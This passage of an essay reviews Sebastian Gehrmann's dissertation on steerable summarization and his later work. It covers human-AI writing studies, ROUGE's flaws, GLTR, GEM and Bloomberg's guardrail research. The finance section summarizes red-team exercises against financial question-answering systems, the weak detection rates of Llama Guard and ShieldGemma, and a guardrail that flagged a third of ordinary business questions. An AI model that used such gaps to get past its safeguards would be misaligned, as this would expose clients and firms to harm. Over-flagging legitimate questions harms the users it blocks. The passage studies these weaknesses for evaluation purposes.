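Anna could also ask a chat assistant to leave out the polar ice caps, or to change the tone or length, which Gehrmann's single hook doesn't control. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), an experiment with an AI writing assistant, participants typed instructions into a box, and some said they felt in control because the suggestions were relevant to those instructions. Their reports are weaker evidence of control than a test of whether the output followed the instructions.

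The best argument for a hook is that the system enforces it, since the summarizer cannot copy from a deselected sentence. This guarantee covers only copying, but it was valuable in 2018 because the summarizer did almost nothing else. The same mask would restrict a model that paraphrases freely much less, because the model could describe the ice caps in its own words. Anna could get a stronger guarantee by deleting the paragraph before she gives the article to a chat assistant, but this might remove context that the model needs for the rest.

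A hook also shows the writer a plan that she can correct. A chat assistant can imitate this by listing the points it will cover and letting her edit the list. However, the list is just more text, so the draft may not follow it. She would have to compare the two, and the red underlines are designed for that kind of check. Since the backward network works on any summary, it could check a chat assistant's draft as easily as Anna's own sentences. So one of the most useful parts of the prototype does not depend on an interpretable summarizer.

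### Do people write better with a model?

Gehrmann assumes that steering a model is better than repairing its drafts. Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues studied draft repair in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (2022). They hired 72 people with experience in writing, journalism or communication, and each summarized ten Reddit posts or ten British news articles. A third wrote from scratch, a third edited AI-generated summaries and a third edited human-written ones. Other people rated the summaries.

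Summaries of Reddit posts were significantly better when people wrote them from scratch than when they edited AI drafts. The quality of news summaries did not differ significantly between the two methods. Editing seemed faster than writing for news, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and each condition had only 12 people. Some participants noticed that they deferred to the draft and stopped looking for the main points themselves.

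This supports Gehrmann's doubts about post-editing. Anna might benefit even less than the participants did, because drafts helped people who knew little about the subject and she wrote the article herself. However, Lai and colleagues did not include a group that could steer the model, so their results do not show that steering would have worked better.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). They fell short of the better of the two when the task was to choose between fixed options (−0.27), but not when it was to create something (+0.19, not significantly different from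 zero). Combinations did best when the person was better than the AI (+0.46), which is probably Anna's position with a 2018 summarizer. When the AI was better, as it would be if a model wrote better abstracts than Anna does, the combination did worse on average than the AI alone (−0.54).

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone returned to the question in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find and analyze the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, they again found that people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35), and newer models have not closed this gap.

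In the 2026 results, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is encouraging for CSI, because in Gehrmann's interface the writer chooses the content and the model writes the sentences. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis for future experiments, because studies that divide the task may differ from the rest in other ways. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas in 2024 they had made no significant difference.

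These averages measure performance, but Gehrmann's argument is also about agency. An abstract could score well without saying what Anna wanted to say. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people felt the strongest ownership of their texts when they wrote without AI help. Personalizing the assistant was associated with a stronger sense of ownership, but AI help did not clearly improve the writing. On a seven-point scale, average quality ratings ranged from 4.06 to 4.39 across the unassisted groups and from 3.72 to 4.13 across the groups with a plain assistant.

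Choosing the content may be enough to make a text feel like their own for some writers but not for others. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) describes earlier research in which academic writers valued the ideas and content of their work, while creative writers valued its form and language. With Gehrmann's hook, the user chooses the ideas and the model supplies most of the language, so it would probably suit a scientist writing an abstract better than a novelist.

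## How to judge generated text: the closing chapter and Gehrmann's later work

In the dissertation's last chapter, Gehrmann questions ROUGE, the measure on which the summarizer had gained two points. He still calls that gain "a strong signal", but he argues that measuring word overlap suits only some writing tasks and misleads even in those.

### Why word overlap is a poor measure

Many writing tasks have no single right answer. A story should hold the reader's attention and keep its characters and timeline consistent, but it doesn't need to share many words with another story written from the same prompt. News summaries suit ROUGE unusually well because they overlap heavily with the opening of the article. Summaries of scientific papers or social media posts leave the writer more freedom.

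ROUGE also favours long summaries. Researchers first used it on summaries of at most 75 bytes, or about 14 words, and later dropped the limit. Suppose a reference summary has ten words. A five-word summary that matches four of them has a recall of 0.4 (the share of the reference it covers) and a precision of 0.8 (the share of its own words that match). A fifteen-word summary that matches seven has a recall of 0.7 and a precision of only 0.47. Gehrmann describes ROUGE as a recall measure, and on recall the second summary scores far higher. Most summarization papers instead report F1, which balances recall and precision, but the longer summary still scores slightly higher (0.56 versus 0.53).

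Newer metrics avoid some of these problems. One compares vector representations of the generated summary and the reference instead of their words, and another checks whether a question-answering model can recover the names in the reference from the generated summary. Gehrmann objects that both still assume the reference has every property a good summary should have.

### Measuring what a text does to its readers

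Gehrmann would rather judge generated text by studying people. In an earlier experiment, he and his colleagues gave readers long documents with no section titles, titles written by people, or titles generated by a machine. The readers had to find information, memorize it, and summarize the document. The titles had little effect on how accurately readers found and memorized information, but a significant effect on how long they took. Readers with titles also wrote longer, more detailed summaries in less time.

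Machine titles saved more time on finding and memorizing, while human titles helped more with summarizing. Gehrmann suspects this is because the machine compressed one sentence from each section, while people described the whole section. The chapter gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much these differences would matter to a reader. But the example is a strong argument against reference-based scores. A metric that compared the machine's titles with the human ones would have penalized every difference, including those that helped people find facts.

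Gehrmann also warns that suggestions can influence the people who receive them, citing a 2018 study by Arnold and colleagues that found predictive keyboards can change the sentiment and length of what people write. If a model offers Anna a more negative summary than she had in mind, she may adopt its tone without noticing. This is awkward for a dissertation about agency, because Anna could control every selection and still end up with the model's view. A fair test would record what she wanted to say before she saw a draft.

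Focused studies like these are expensive and difficult to design, so Gehrmann also recommends releasing a tool and learning from emails, online discussions and server logs, as he did with LSTMVis. He admits that this feedback is noisy and that some tools, such as a fake news generator, are too easily abused to be released this way.

### Outside researchers re-examine the summarizer

Two other groups had people judge the bottom-up summarizer's output. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) took 100 summaries from each of three systems and had nine crowdworkers check every sentence against the article. They counted a summary as incorrect if it had even one incorrect sentence. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked three people who had written about summarization to rate summaries of 100 articles. The raters gave scores from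 1 to 5 for coherence (whether the sentences build on each other), consistency (whether the article supports the facts), fluency, and relevance (whether the summary picks the important content). Both groups used CNN-DM, as Gehrmann had.

| Measure | Pointer-generator | Bottom-up | First three sentences | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (Fabbri and colleagues) | 35.99 | 38.15 | 36.06 | – |
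| Incorrect summaries (Falke and colleagues) | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Coherence | 3.29 | 2.73 | 4.16 | 3.26 |
| Consistency | 4.65 | 4.25 | 4.98 | 4.47 |
| Fluency | 4.79 | 4.42 | 4.94 | 4.79 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.38 | 4.14 | 3.77 |

The bottom-up model beat the pointer-generator on ROUGE but scored lower on every quality that human judges rated. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the bottom-up summaries were slightly shorter (54.4 words on average, against 59.7). The relevance score is perhaps the most disappointing, though the gap is small, because the content selector's only purpose is to choose important content.

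Falke and colleagues found that the bottom-up system often joined a subject and an object from different parts of a complex sentence. For example, one article reported that England's first-choice right-back looked set to leave Liverpool, but the summary said that England's Premier League clubs were set to leave. Falke and colleagues suspect that more abstractive systems make more mistakes, but the bottom-up system hardly paraphrases, so the mask is a more likely cause. Every time it interrupts a copied passage, the model can attach the wrong subject to a verb.

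If that is right, a writer who steers more in the writing interface might get more of these errors, because deselecting a sentence extends the mask. Anna's sentence about water being wet, which also had the wrong subject, looks similar to the Liverpool one. Neither group tested the interface, so this remains a guess.

The ratings also have weaknesses. In *SummEval*, the experts could see each other's scores in a second round, and their ratings barely correlated with those of crowdworkers. However, Falke and colleagues checked their crowdworkers against expert labels and found good agreement, and their overall findings are consistent with those of *SummEval*.

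Fabbri and colleagues also found that the experts rated the human-written references lower than the first three sentences of the article. Many references were bullet points strung together, sometimes with links to other stories. A high ROUGE score on this dataset therefore meant that a summary resembled a rather poor one. Across the rated systems, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and the experts' judgments was 0.07 for coherence and 0.24 for relevance, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlations for ROUGE-1 were higher, at 0.25 and 0.41.

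So the result that Gehrmann could add a readable step without losing quality holds for ROUGE and fails for human judgment.

### Colouring words by how predictable they are

The last chapter also discusses abuse of generated text, such as fake reviews or news. Some researchers were training classifiers to detect generated text. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) instead built GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room), a tool that leaves the decision to a person.

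For each position i in a text, the tool gives a language model the surrounding words and has it rank every word that could appear there. GPT-2, one of the two models in the public version, sees only the words before position i. The tool then looks up the rank of the word that the author actually used. It colours a word green if it is in the top 10, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. Charts above the text show the same information in bulk, along with the model's uncertainty at each position, measured as entropy:

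Hᵢ = − Σ_w p(w | context) × log p(w | context)

The sum runs over all words w in the vocabulary, and Hᵢ is low when the model is nearly sure of the next word.

This works because most generators choose words they rank highly, which keeps the text fluent. People use unlikely words more often, even where a model would be confident about the next word. A generated article about unicorns in the Andes was mostly green and yellow with no purple, while a *New York Times* article had plenty of red and purple.

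Gehrmann and colleagues compared 150 generated texts with 150 human ones. A simple classifier based only on the number of words in each colour reached an AUC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, compared with 0.63 for a classifier based on the words themselves.

They then tested the tool on 35 student volunteers from a university course on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colours, took a short tutorial, and judged five more with them. Each set had two texts from GPT-2, one from Heliograf (the *Washington Post*'s automated reporter) and two from the *New York Times*. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%.

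That is a large improvement, but the colours may not explain all of it. The round with the tool always came second, so the students had already practised and had just watched a tutorial. Texts were assigned to the rounds at random, which rules out easier texts as the explanation, but not practice. The students' starting score is also lower than it sounds, because three of every five texts were fake and a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%.

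*A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) calls GLTR "a major milestone" and describes a follow-up that fed GLTR's output to a neural network, which decided without a person whether the text was generated. *DeepTrust* (2022) reports that GLTR does worse on text from models other than GPT-2 and BERT, the two it uses for its rankings.

Gehrmann and colleagues also foresaw that detection would be harder if a generator continued from a hidden piece of text, because its word choices would depend on text the detector doesn't have. This was a special case in 2019, but text from a chat assistant nearly always depends on an instruction that the reader doesn't have. The 72% figure applies to GPT-2 and a newsroom system of the time, and doesn't show how well people could spot text from the models of 2026.

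### From a single score to a list of failures

After Harvard, Gehrmann went to Google, where he focused on model evaluation, according to *Sebastian Gehrmann*, a speaker biography from AI Data Analytics Network. In 2021 he and many other researchers launched GEM, a shared benchmark for text generation. One of its aims was to repair the data as well as test the models. Over 70% of the reference summaries in XSum, a popular news dataset, contained information missing from the article, and the GEM researchers released a version filtered for faithfulness.

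*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) expanded the dissertation's few pages on evaluation into a long survey. A section titled "The Myth of the Single Reliable Number" covers evidence that a text's language and content can vary separately, so one score cannot describe both. Gehrmann and his coauthors found that every paper introducing a summarization model at the field's main conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used nothing else.

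The survey criticizes CNN-DM more harshly than Gehrmann did in the dissertation, calling it "no longer a useful summarization dataset". Its creators built it to test reading comprehension. The survey cites Gehrmann's own 2018 paper on bottom-up summarization to show that models can exploit the articles' tendency to put important facts first.

Gehrmann and colleagues want developers to publish evaluation reports that show where a model fails, instead of a ranking. They re-analyzed 33 models on news about COVID-19, a topic missing from the older test sets, and found that the models consistently scored lower than on the original tests. Developers could then tell users how much to expect scores to drop on new topics, which is more useful to an editor than a model's rank.

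The survey also describes problems with human studies, which the dissertation prefers. Crowdworkers can give different results on different days of the week. The survey cites an estimate that detecting a one-point difference between translation systems on a 100-point scale would take 10,000 perfect judgments. In another project, careful fact-checking by people cost about $30 for each 300-word text. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam still consider human evaluation essential, but they argue that it is more valuable to measure how well a text serves its purpose than to rate the text itself. Most of their survey still covers ratings of the text, because that is what most researchers had collected.

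They checked 66 recent papers against their recommendations, and the average paper followed about 27% of them. None of the 48 papers with a human evaluation had worked out in advance how many judgments the evaluation needed.

### Testing guardrails on financial questions

Gehrmann then moved to Bloomberg, first as head of natural language processing and later as head of responsible AI. TWIML AI's biography, *Sebastian Gehrmann*, describes the aim of the second job as "trustworthy, transparent, and reliable" AI.

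The main publication from this period is *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), by Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues. It concerns guardrails, separate programs that check a language model's inputs or outputs and flag anything unsafe. Developers usually design them for the general public, with categories such as violence and hate speech. Those categories miss some of the risks a financial firm faces. An answer that recommends a stock may break rules on investment advice, and an answer that reveals what one client has been asking about may help another client trade unfairly.

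The authors defined 14 risk categories and collected 10,400 inputs from exercises in which people tried to get unsafe responses from financial question-answering systems. Annotators judged 5,898 of the inputs unsafe. With its standard instructions, Meta's guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught 22% of these inputs and 12% of the unsafe outputs. Adding the financial categories to the instructions of Google's guardrail ShieldGemma raised the share of unsafe inputs it caught from 10% to 35%. But it then also flagged 32.8% of 649 ordinary business questions, which would make it useless in practice.

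Some of this failure arises because these guardrails weren't built to stop investment advice. A fairer comparison uses the category closest to their intended purpose, which covers violence, weapons, self-harm and similar topics. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.94 on its developers' own test and 0.34 on the financial data. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions differ somewhat, but argue that this doesn't explain most of the drop.

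Gehrmann paired this result with a second study in his 2025 talk *Mitigating AI Content Risks in Finance*. Researchers gave language models more than 5,000 harmful questions, with and without related Wikipedia pages. For one small model, Llama 3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% when it received the pages. The share rose even when the pages were safe. The scores came from another guardrail model, Llama Guard 2, so the exact rates deserve some caution. Gehrmann concluded, "We must evaluate systems in the context they are deployed in".

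Bloomberg has since adopted the argument as a company position. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the company cites the 2025 paper and says that "single-layer safeguards are insufficient". It also uses the research to argue that firms mostly need to update their existing governance rather than build new structures. Bloomberg has an interest in this conclusion because it sells technology to these firms. In UK Tech News' *In conversation with Bloomberg's Amanda Stent* (2026), Stent presents the risk categories as the first of their kind for capital markets.

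### Did the dissertation foreshadow the later work?

The dissertation mentions finance once, in a passing remark at the end of a section about proteins and painting. Gehrmann writes that medical or financial applications will become imaginable only "once these ethical concerns are appropriately addressed". The remark is too brief to be read as a plan for his job at Bloomberg.

Gehrmann clearly still distrusted single scores in his later work. The summarizer's higher ROUGE score did not reflect its factual errors, much as Llama Guard 3's score of 0.94 did not reflect its weakness on financial data. But others shared this distrust. The 2022 survey collects twenty years of similar complaints, many of them older than the dissertation, so his years of work on evaluation at Google may explain the later papers as well as the dissertation does.

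Attention to effects on people carried over less completely. The finance paper discusses who could be harmed by a bad answer, including clients, firms and whole markets. However, its experiments only count violations in text, while the section-title experiment measured effects on what readers did.

Collaborative interfaces mostly disappeared from this line of work. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam leave interpretability out of their survey because it "may be seen as orthogonal" to evaluation, and they exclude interactive systems such as dialogue. They note that researchers had not agreed on what a planning step inside a text generator should look like or how to evaluate one. The dissertation had offered an answer to the first question, but they do not present it as one in the survey.

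Gehrmann himself draws only a narrow link between the dissertation and his later work. The survey cites the dissertation for its definition of text generation as planning what to say and then putting it into fluent language, and the 2025 slides don't mention it. The idea that the doubts in the last chapter led to his later work is therefore an inference from the similarity of the arguments.

The finance work also shifts human control from the user to the firm. Anna could change the model's plan before it wrote a sentence. At a financial firm, a guardrail flags a question or an answer, and a reviewer may then investigate, escalate the case or remove a user's access. This resembles the power to dismiss harmful output in Gehrmann's principle of controlled autonomy, except that the firm may use it against the user.
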